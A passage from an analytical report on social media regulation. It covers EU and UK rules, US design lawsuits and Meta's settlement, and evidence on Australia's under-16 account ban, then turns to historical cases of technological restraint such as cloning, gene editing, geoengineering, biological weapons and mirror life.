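The answers are consistent if the worst situation is being the only person without the app. On these averages, a TikTok user who leaves alone is $59 worse off than if they had stayed. If everyone left, the same user would be $28 better off than now. A user who leaves alone is therefore $87 worse off than if nobody had TikTok. For Instagram the difference is $57. Much of what people would demand for leaving an app reflects a harm that the app itself creates, so counting it as a benefit overstates the app's value.

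In the 2023 version, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the apps existed. A 2024 version lowered these shares to 60% and 46%, according to *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*. A large minority of TikTok users and about half of Instagram users were still no worse off. The participants were students, who may depend more than older people on what their peers use, and $10 is not much to pay for abolishing Instagram. Answers about a few weeks without an app may not predict how people would feel after years without it, when they might have found better ways to keep in touch or might miss it more.

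The finding weakens the claim that heavy use proves benefit, but it doesn't mean that governments should ban the apps. Students who would rather have no TikTok than the present one might prefer a less compulsive version to either. The finding also suggests that telling unhappy users to delete their accounts is poor advice, because people who quit while others stay are left out.

### The Digital Services Act

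The European Union's Digital Services Act covers any company whose platform has at least 45 million monthly users in the bloc. Each year, the company must assess the risks its service creates, including risks to minors and mental health, and pay for an independent audit. It must also take reasonable measures against those risks and let approved researchers study its data. It may not show minors advertisements based on profiling (using personal data to predict a person's interests), and it must offer all users at least one feed without profiling. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

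In 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case within weeks, and TikTok withdrew the rewards scheme from the EU that summer. The Commission did not issue its first fine under the act until December 2025, when it ordered X, formerly Twitter, to pay €120 million. According to Economx's *Veszélyben a TikTok Európában?*, the Commission found that X's blue tick misled users, that its advertising database was not transparent enough, and that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

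The Commission has since turned to design features that keep people watching. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay and its recommendations. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, it called for TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommendation system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. Meta answered that its accounts for teenagers already let parents block Instagram at night and limit daily use to 15 minutes (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*).

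In November the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* added the preliminary finding that the more a user watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok's "For You" feed recommends. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected this as "fundamentally inaccurate".

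These findings on design are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine. The Commission has made more progress on simpler requirements. At the end of November 2026, Meta avoided a fine by promising to let people report illegal content in two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 it had taken before. It has four months to make the change, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The change is easy to verify, but whether it makes anyone safer depends on what Meta does with the reports. The Commission's case on the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram was still open.

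### The British duties and limits on feeds

The British Online Safety Act of 2023 also requires platforms to assess risks, and the regulator Ofcom publishes codes on how to comply. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to keep them from seeing pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Under the codes, platforms whose recommendations could show children such material should filter young users' feeds. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

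Ofcom's fines in 2025 were much smaller and went to minor services. It fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, and a pornography company £1 million for inadequate age checks. The clearest measured effect is that visits to pornography sites from Britain fell by about a third in the months after age checks became compulsory. But many people also began using virtual private networks, which make them appear to be in another country, so some of those missing from the British figures may still be visiting the sites.

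Under an older British code on children's data, in force since 2021, online services should turn profiling off by default for children unless they have a good reason not to. Steve Wood, a former British deputy information commissioner, counted 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap made to protect children between 2017 and 2024, with a peak in 2021. YouTube, for instance, turned autoplay off by default for users under 18. The timing suggests that the code influenced companies, but the count doesn't measure whether children were better off.

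In 2024 California passed a law against giving minors personalised "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. A federal appeals court let most of it stand in 2025 but blocked a provision on hiding like counts on First Amendment grounds. American legislators therefore have less freedom than European legislators to regulate a platform's design.

Experiments with feeds give some idea of what such rules could achieve. During the 2020 election project, researchers gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed, and those on Facebook saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. The *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* study tested smaller changes on 58 students. Removing the news feed and reminding students what they had come to do both helped them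 avoid distraction, but some found the reminders annoying and some worried about missing out without the feed. These trials measured use and distraction more directly than mental health, which does not necessarily improve in proportion as use falls.

Notifications are another target. In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), people who said Facebook was causing problems in their lives received 27.4% more notifications than others. That may be because notifications draw people in, or only because people who post and comment more receive more replies. A company could find out by switching notifications off for a random group of users.

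### Lawsuits over defective design

Section 230 shields American platforms from most claims over what users post, so lawyers have sued over how the products are designed. They argue that a company that builds infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications to hold a child's attention is responsible for the results, much as a carmaker is for a defective brake. The companies deny causing a mental health crisis and argue that Section 230 still protects them. A jury in such a case has to decide whether a platform harmed one person, rather than estimate an average effect.

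In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the case of a young woman who blamed them for her depression and anxiety. It awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owes $4.2 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies have appealed. Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026) reports that more than 3,300 similar cases are pending in California's courts and that over 1,000 school districts have also sued. One small district in Kentucky was due to receive $27 million in settlements. Many of the test cases have ended in settlements, which spare both sides the risk of a trial but don't resolve whether the platforms caused the harm.

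The states obtained more extensive changes. In August 2026, days into a federal trial, Meta agreed to settle with nearly all of them without admitting wrongdoing, subject to a judge's approval. The settlement and a separate agreement with Texas could cost Meta about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). About $12.7 billion of this is guaranteed and spread over ten years, according to Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?*. That is roughly $1.3 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

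Meta's settlement would limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifted these restrictions. Meta would also silence most notifications at night and during school hours and hide like counts. If other platforms accepted similar terms, the limit would fall to one hour and the block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). This condition protects Meta from losing teenagers to competitors, but it also addresses a real problem, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok.

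### Whether companies will comply in form only

A strong argument for design rules is that a company decides whether the next video starts by itself and which posts a user sees, and can change these features for millions of people at once. Changing a default also leaves the useful parts of the service in place. And if everyone on a platform gets the same limits, no teenager has to give up a feature that their friends still have.

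The opposing argument is that companies earn money from attention, so the most effective changes would reduce their revenue the most. Seat belts don't reduce a carmaker's sales, but a platform shows fewer advertisements when people leave sooner. Its managers therefore have a reason to add protections that look good in a report but barely affect use. Duffy cites researchers at New York University and Northeastern University who found in 2026 that 66% of Instagram's safety tools for young people either did not work or were too hard to find. The researchers also found that users could easily dismiss reminders to take a break. Meta replied that the reminders were working as intended, since it wanted young people to make their own decisions unless a parent set a strict limit.

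Risk assessments can fail in the same way. In preliminary findings of December 2026, the Commission said that Meta had identified scam advertising as a danger in each of its first four annual assessments under the Digital Services Act, but that the risk had stayed largely the same (Help Net Security, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*, 2026). Meta rejects the findings and says that it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Those figures don't show whether users were any safer, because they don't include the scam ads that Meta missed.

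The settlement with the states is open to similar objections. Personalised recommendations stay, and teenagers or their parents have to choose the chronological feed or turn off autoplay. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff and internal data, but its recommendations are mostly non-binding, and the states apparently have to keep its reports confidential, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, complains that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm".

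Béjar thinks more highly of the section on age assurance because it sets targets for how often Meta may mistake a minor for an adult and requires outside tests. The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026) reports that he wants regulators to judge Meta on "effectiveness, not effort". That standard is a good answer to the charge of compliance in form only, but it is easier to apply to age checks than to mental health. An auditor can count misclassified users, but there is no agreement on how much depression a feed should be allowed to cause or how to attribute depression to a feed.

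Regulators could learn more by making companies test their protections on randomly chosen users and publish the results. Platforms already run such tests to find out which designs hold people's attention. The settlement may provide another natural experiment, since Florida and New Mexico did not join it. If Meta applies the new limits only in the participating states, researchers could compare teenagers there with those in Florida and New Mexico, as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges.

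## Age bans on social media

Design rules keep teenagers on a platform and try to make it less harmful, whereas an age ban amounts to abandoning social media for everyone below the limit. Legislators who choose a ban don't have to decide how much harm to allow from a feed. They also hope to free teenagers who stay on an app because their friends do, since a ban should remove the friends too. Australia was the first country to try a national ban.

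### How the Australian law works

The Australian parliament passed a law setting a minimum age for social media accounts in late 2024 and gave platforms a year to prepare. One senator questioned whether anyone could enforce it, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 39, 2024-25*. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. They must close existing underage accounts, stop children from opening new ones and deal with attempts to get around the limit.

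Each company has to work out whether the law covers its service, and a court settles any dispute. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, named ten platforms it considered covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The government can exempt services through rules like those in the Minister for Communications' *Explanatory Statement* (2025), and it exempted services used mainly for messaging or games.

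Companies can choose how to check ages, but the regulator told them that asking users their age is not enough. They may not make a government identity document the only option. The maximum fine for a company that broke the law was initially A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and children may still watch whatever a platform shows to people without accounts.

The large platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and another 310,000 by March, according to Biometric Update (2026). The first figure is roughly two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 16, so many must have been duplicates or inactive. Surveys of children are a better guide to the law's effect.

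### The first three months

The regulator is evaluating the law with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. Just before the law took effect, it surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent. It surveyed 1,021 of these pairs again in March and April 2026, according to the Social Research Centre's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026). The table gives results from the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) for the 803 children who were still under 16.

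| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Used social media without their parent knowing (share of users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

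The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only a twentieth. About 13% of the children had an account before the law and none afterwards. Most of these children kept using a restricted platform without an account, and only 3% of all the children gave up both their accounts and the platforms. YouTube accounts for much of this, because nearly three-quarters of the children used it and anyone can watch it without logging in. Losing an account still matters, because a child without one generally can't post or exchange messages, and the platform has less data on what will keep that child watching.

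Children said they used social media as often as before, and their well-being hardly changed. About 65% thought the law had not affected them. Messaging probably replaced some of what children had done on the restricted platforms, although the survey can't show a causal link. Only parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12 became less aware of their children's use. Some of them may have assumed that the law had solved the problem.

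The change in what children believe about their peers may prove important. If teenagers use an app because everyone else seems to, they will feel less pressure to join when they believe fewer people use it. The share who said that children without social media are missing out also fell, from 43% to 36%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed.

The evaluation has no comparison group, so it can't separate the law's effect from other changes. The children were a few months older at the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so the law may have had a larger effect than the measured one. But some children may have hidden their accounts from a government survey after the law took effect. The regulator is also assessing a law that it enforces, although outside academics reviewed the report.

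### A comparison at the sixteenth birthday

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) tried to provide a comparison group in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, published in the BMJ. They recruited 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect and surveyed 408 of them again three months after. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts.

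The researchers used regression discontinuity, which compares people on either side of a threshold. Someone who turned 16 last month is much like someone who will turn 16 next month, except that the law applies only to the younger one. If the law works, daily use should jump at the sixteenth birthday.

The researchers found no clear jump at age 16, but their study was too small to detect anything except a huge one. Only 87 participants were close enough to 16 for the main comparison. The estimated effect on daily use was a fall of 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83. The law could have worked almost perfectly or backfired badly and still produced a result in that range. The researchers had planned the study to detect a drop from 90% to 45%.

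Simpler figures from the same study are weak evidence of a modest effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over, and hardly changed among those aged 12 and 13. These groups are small, and use tends to rise with age anyway.

Even a much larger study of this kind could miss the benefit that supporters of the ban most want. If 15-year-olds left Instagram and their 16-year-old friends then found it less interesting, use would fall on both sides of the age threshold, and no jump would appear there.

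### Three explanations for the weak effect

Poor enforcement explains a large part of the early result. Of the children who still had accounts in the regulator's survey, 50.2% said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said a platform had estimated their age wrongly. Among the under-16s in the BMJ study who were still using restricted platforms, about two-thirds had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age.

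Some children also kept their accounts through evasion. In the regulator's survey, 37.1% of the children who kept accounts had listed their age as 16 or over. This was also a failure of enforcement, since platforms were not supposed to rely on the age users gave. About 12% used tricks such as make-up or someone else's identity document, 11% had help from a parent, and 7% used a virtual private network. These methods may be uncommon only because children don't yet need them, so better checks could lead to more evasion. In Britain, however, recorded visits to pornography sites fell after age checks began, despite such evasion.

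The law may also need more time. In Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026), Louise Holly, a digital health researcher at the University of Geneva, says it was unrealistic to expect people's habits to change radically in three months. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, whose state plan led to the national law, told CBS News in *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* that part of the aim was to reach children before they got hooked. A 15-year-old in 2026 may have had accounts for years, but a child who was 9 when the law took effect could reach 16 without having had one.

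These explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | If platforms check every account | If enforcement stays weak |
|---|---|---|
| Poor enforcement | Accounts and use fall quickly on the platforms that check | Little changes |
| Evasion | Accounts fall, then recover as children find ways around the checks | Little changes |
| Too little time | Use falls gradually | Use still falls gradually, mainly among children who had no account before the law |

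Researchers could test this if platforms introduced strict checks at different times. If Snapchat began checking every account in March and TikTok in September, researchers could see whether children's use of Snapchat fell first and whether it stayed down. They would also need to compare 13-year-olds in 2027 with 13-year-olds in 2025, because a gradual change should be clearest among children who grew up under the law. Phone data would help, since children may not admit to breaking a rule, and the regulator is already tracking some participants' phones.

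The results published so far cover only the first three months. The regulator scheduled further surveys for June–July 2026, the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, and Barnes and colleagues planned a follow-up for December 2026. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* describes a plan to survey adolescents in four waves.

Keeping the same families in the regulator's evaluation will be difficult. Just over half of the pairs in the three-month survey came from a commercial panel that people can choose to join. The Social Research Centre, which runs the fieldwork, expected to keep only 27% of that panel after one year and 8% after two, compared with 78% of its randomly recruited panel after two years. If families who are struggling with the restrictions drop out more often, the later results will look too favourable.

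### What an age check can do

Age assurance can mean asking for a date of birth, estimating age from a face or behaviour, or verifying it against an official record. In *CBS News' 60 Minutes Transcript*, a boy just short of 16 tried to open accounts on Snapchat and TikTok, and both refused him. This is some evidence that the platforms screen new users, but it doesn't show what happens when a child lies about their age or already has an account.

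Estimating age from a face is convenient but too imprecise to separate a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Suppose a tool's estimates are right on average, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. A platform could admit everyone who looks at least 16, or it could admit those who look at least 18 and ask everyone else for more proof of age.

| Actual age | Passes if the cut-off is 16 | Passes if the cut-off is 18 |
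|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2% | Less than 0.1% |
| 15 | 25% | 2% |
| 17 | 75% | 25% |
| 20 | More than 99% | 91% |

The lower cut-off lets in a quarter of 15-year-olds, while the higher one makes three-quarters of 17-year-olds prove their age in some other way, although the law allows them an account. Better tools would reduce both errors, but any platform that relies on estimates has to trade one against the other.

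### The September 2026 enforcement law

The Australian parliament soon strengthened the regulator's powers. The new law, which received assent on 11 September 2026, doubled the maximum fine to A$99 million (about US$71 million), according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push* (2026). Pinsent Masons (2026) reported an objection that the original law had not had enough time to work. Communications minister Anika Wells accused the companies of doing the "absolute bare minimum".

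The regulator's greater access to evidence may be the more important change. Previously it could demand information from a platform, but now it can also demand internal documents and question other companies, such as app stores and suppliers of age checks. Angus and Parker point out in *Australia's social media ban has an enforcement problem* that this lets the regulator test a platform's claims against evidence from the company that runs the checks. The US$71 million fine is still small for the largest companies. Meta takes in that much in about three hours. A review of Australia's online safety law had recommended fines based on a percentage of worldwide turnover, perhaps 5%.

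The change should help most if poor enforcement is the main problem. If so, account-holding should fall faster in the surveys from the end of 2026 onward than it did before. Having more documents helps a regulator less when a child borrows a parent's phone.

In November 2026 Australia also passed a duty-of-care law, which makes platforms responsible for users' safety and takes effect a year later. Companies that break it can be fined up to 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater, according to Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). For Meta, 5% would be about $10 billion, roughly 140 times the maximum fine under the age law. Industry groups complain that the law is vague about which content is harmful and may lead platforms to remove too much.

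Angus and Parker think this duty may be the better reform, because keeping teenagers off a few platforms doesn't fix the platforms' design. In a speech on the enforcement bill, the independent MP Sophie Scamps argued that an age ban can even make children less safe (Scamps 2026). A child who claims to be an adult gets recommendations meant for adults and loses the protections platforms give minors. That is a good argument for regulating design alongside an age limit, since some children will get past any check.

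### Age limits in other countries

French legislators approved a ban on accounts for children under 15, but the country's top court struck it down in August 2026. Türkiye's rules took effect only in November. The British government announced plans in June 2026 to stop platforms from offering their services to under-16s. Barnes and colleagues describe the British approach as broadly similar to Australia's, with additional restrictions.

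The European Commission proposed a more gradual system in September 2026. Under its KIDS Act, children under 13 could not have social media accounts, and people could open their own from age 15. At 13 and 14, they could spend up to an hour a day on a limited account set up by a guardian, who would also approve their contacts, according to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* (2026). Children aged 3 to 12 could use a guardian's account to watch videos on services made for them.

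The proposal combines this partial abandonment with regulation for everyone under 18. Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children* explains that it would ban infinite scroll without stopping points, notifications during sleeping hours and unsolicited contact from strangers. The largest platforms would have to show in advance how they would comply and submit their plans to an independent auditor. A limited account gives parents a legal way to introduce their children to social media, which may reduce the temptation to lie about a child's age, but it requires parents who are willing and able to supervise.

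Age limits and age-checking methods are likely to be controversial, and some governments, including Spain's, already want a higher minimum age. Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act* estimates that the proposal could take a year or more to become law.

### Speech and the comparison with alcohol

Noah Jones, who was 15 when the Australian ban began, is a witness in a High Court challenge to it. Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech, but the court recognises a freedom of political communication because voters need information. A law may restrict that freedom if the restriction serves a legitimate purpose and is proportionate to it. Jones calls social media "the modern town square" and asks why young people should lose access to information.

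One reply is that the law only stops children from having accounts, so they can still read or watch anything a platform shows without one. But taking part in politics also means posting, replying and organising, which usually require an account. Malinauskas argues that government has a role because the companies already decide, for profit, who sees what. This justifies some regulation, but a court may still ask whether rules on platform design could protect children while restricting their speech less.

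The Australian government compares its ban to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Many teenagers drink illegally, but few people conclude that a drinking age is useless. Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin found in 2009 that Americans drank on 21% more days once they reached the legal age of 21, and that their death rate rose by 9%. An age limit can therefore do a lot of good even when many people ignore it.

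The comparison with alcohol is weaker in other respects. The evidence that alcohol kills young people is far stronger than the evidence that social media causes depression. But supporters of age bans also cite other harms, and some are parents whose children were blackmailed by strangers over intimate photographs. Strict limits on contact from strangers, as in the EU proposal, would address that danger without closing children's accounts.

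### Privacy and isolation

A website can't exclude children without checking adults too, and a careless company may keep what it collects, whereas a bartender can recognise most adults at a glance and keeps no copy of a customer's licence. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a supplier might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity document images, which the supplier had used to review age appeals. Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban* reports a warning from three American researchers that tougher checks could make more people hand over such documents and push young users toward sites with less moderation.

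The EU's answer is to require zero-knowledge proofs for the main account limits. These let someone prove that they are over 15 without revealing their name or date of birth. A trusted body checks the person's age once, and the website's operator then learns only whether the person is old enough. This would remove much of the privacy objection if it worked as designed, but a child could still use an adult's phone, and people without suitable documents would need another way to prove their age.

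Critics also worry that a ban will isolate young people. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that many adolescents regard social media as critical to their social lives. The loss may be greatest for teenagers who have few people like themselves nearby, such as gay teenagers in small towns. In the regulator's survey, a small proportion of children said it had become harder to communicate or they felt less connected, while others reported better relationships and less pressure to be online.

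Supporters can reply that teenagers miss little if their friends leave too, and that messaging services remain available to them. But this defence depends on effective enforcement. In the regulator's survey, 37% of children had an account both before the law and three months later, while 13% had lost all of theirs. A child who loses an account while most friends keep theirs is in much the same position as someone who quits alone.

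## Technologies given up and whether the decision lasted

Australia's age limit is only a year old, too recent to show whether such a decision lasts. Two surveys have collected some older cases. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas keeps an unfinished list of about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, and describes some of them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). AI Impacts studied only three, but in more depth.

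### How the surveys chose their cases

Maas includes almost any technology that people could apparently have developed sooner or chose not to develop. Some came after long delays, such as the flying shuttle, which was introduced in 1733 after weavers had worked for about five thousand years without it. Others were deliberately refused, such as the bomb Edward Teller planned, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima and was never built.

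AI Impacts looked for technologies that people held back from despite a strong incentive to pursue them. Its examples include geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately infect them. This is faster than waiting for people to catch the disease. Researchers ran at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018. AI Impacts thinks challenge trials could have brought Covid-19 vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. But nobody tested a Covid vaccine this way until regulators had approved several based on ordinary trials. Research ethics boards were wary, partly because doctors at first had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill.

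Both surveys picked cases because somebody had held back, so they can't show how often that happens. Giving up 160 technologies would make restraint normal if people had seriously considered 200, but very rare if they had considered 20,000. Maas argues that his list is probably too short, because a weapon that nobody built leaves few records, while arms races are well remembered. That is plausible, but nobody has counted the technologies that people considered and then built. The surveys are more useful for learning when restraint is possible than for estimating how likely it is.

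### Whether the technologies worked

A sceptic can object that many of these technologies, including several of Maas's examples, were no good. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars, which buyers saw as more masculine and better for touring. But the batteries of the time were heavy and stored little energy, and from 1912 an electric starter spared drivers of petrol cars from cranking the engine by hand. Project Westford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off a belt of copper needles in orbit, worked in 1963, but the military lost interest because communications satellites did the job better. Maas also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but historians have since found that the government restricted guns without banning them, and that villagers kept many to protect their crops from animals.

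One way to tell restraint from ordinary commercial failure is to see whether people still refuse a technology after it gets cheaper or more useful. If they do, a norm or a law is probably part of the reason. Electric cars, by contrast, returned once lithium-ion batteries were good enough, which suggests that taste had not been the main obstacle.

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that governments will give up a technology even when they know it works. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, and most of them ended without a bomb. Sweden worked on a bomb into the 1960s, then gave up, partly because it expected American help in a war with the Soviet Union. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, which also protected them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and international inspectors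 later checked its account. Most of these governments saw value in nuclear weapons, but they had another source of security or too much to lose.

AI Impacts raises a related doubt about whether its own cases show resistance to a strong temptation. Its biggest reason for doubt is that a technology can be worth a great deal to society but little to anyone in a position to develop it. If Pfizer had finished testing its vaccine a month earlier, thousands more people would have lived, but the company might have sold no more doses. The same doubt probably rules out much of Maas's list. In the cases below, the technology works or probably would, but the temptation to use it varies greatly.

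### Human cloning and gene editing

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. They had needed 277 attempts to produce one lamb. Many countries soon outlawed the cloning of people. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research, and the United States still has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has produced evidence of a cloned child, though a company linked to a religious sect claimed one in 2002.

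The technical obstacles to human cloning have shrunk. Chinese scientists reported two cloned macaques in 2018, and companies clone dogs and horses for paying customers. The norm against cloning people has held even though some of the practical reasons for it are gone. But the Chinese team transferred 79 embryos to get two healthy monkeys, and no respectable clinic would accept such odds for a human pregnancy. The norm has also never been tested by much demand, since infertile couples can use fertility treatment or donated eggs and sperm.

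Gene editing could attract more demand because parents might want to spare a child a disease. Edits to an embryo are heritable, so the child can pass them on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to disable a gene that most strains of HIV need to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the girls gained little from the experiment. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people. A third child with edited genes was born the following year.

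He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and ignored Chinese guidelines to create gene-edited babies. Several foreign scientists knew something of his plans, and some urged him to stop, but none raised a public alarm. The world found out because a journalist came across the trial's registration, and He then went public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. The professional norm was therefore poor at detecting a breach, though fairly good at punishing one. The threat of prison can't have been what restrained other Chinese scientists before 2018, because China made such experiments an explicit crime only in 2021.

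Nobody has announced another birth from a gene-edited embryo. A team led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing and that none explicitly permitted it. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for it. Most couples who carry a genetic disease also have an alternative, because clinics can test several embryos and implant one without the disease.

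Pressure on this norm is growing, however. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money to develop embryo editing, and scientific societies for cell and gene therapy responded by calling for a ten-year moratorium. If editing became safe, the largest market would probably be parents who want healthier or more capable children than embryo testing can give them. Their demand would put the norm under much more pressure than it has faced so far.

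### Solar geoengineering

Opponents of geoengineering intervened while it was still being researched. In 2021 Harvard researchers wanted to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment. The flight would have released nothing, and the later experiment it was meant to prepare for would have released no more than a couple of kilograms of mineral dust. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with Swedish environmental groups, and an advisory committee recommended postponing the flight. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024.

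The dust was harmless in such quantities. Opponents worried that experiments would make deployment seem normal and weaken the will to cut emissions. Some also feared that a world that came to depend on reflective particles would warm very quickly if people stopped releasing them. These concerns are reasons to distrust even harmless research, and no experiment could resolve them.

AI Impacts isn't surprised that nobody has deployed geoengineering yet, because it would work within months or years and the worst effects of warming still lie ahead, so governments can wait. But research would have to come first and takes decades, so this doesn't explain why there has been so little of it. AI Impacts attributes the lack of research to the scientific community, which is small enough for a few respected people to decide what is acceptable and to change it. The Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen called for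 research in a 2006 essay, and AI Impacts reports that the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in the two years after a prominent scientist broke the taboo.

Most of those papers rely on computer models, but outdoor work is becoming harder to prevent. An American start-up released balloons containing sulphur dioxide over Mexico in 2022 without asking permission, and the Mexican government said it would ban such experiments. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to geoengineering research, including small outdoor trials, and the company Stardust raised $60 million to develop reflective particles. No treaty forbids any of this for all countries. Satellites would easily detect a large deployment, but the prospect of detection might not deter a country suffering from deadly heat.

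### Biological weapons

Governments gave up biological weapons through a treaty with no inspectors. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. His advisers thought germs made poor weapons, because they act slowly and can drift back over the troops who release them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it had good reason to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons.

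The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on agents such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

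Inspections would have made cheating harder, though perhaps only slightly, because the same fermenters can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. Without inspections, a government that suspects a rival of cheating has little to reassure it. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

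AI Impacts cites the Soviet case as the best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider wrong. The treaty still achieved something, because a country that has to hide a weapon can't openly threaten anyone with it. No country now admits to having a biological weapons programme, and no army has used germs on a large scale since the Second World War. It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed to this. If germs are poor weapons, armies would mostly have avoided them anyway, but the Soviet leadership evidently thought they were worth spending a great deal of money on.

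### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Cells build proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make small mirror-image proteins. Building a bacterium entirely from mirror-image molecules would be far harder, and nobody has come close to doing it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should try to make a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it either. It could feed on the few nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, such as glycerol, and might spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. The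 scientists thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. The group included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working toward a mirror cell and stopped.

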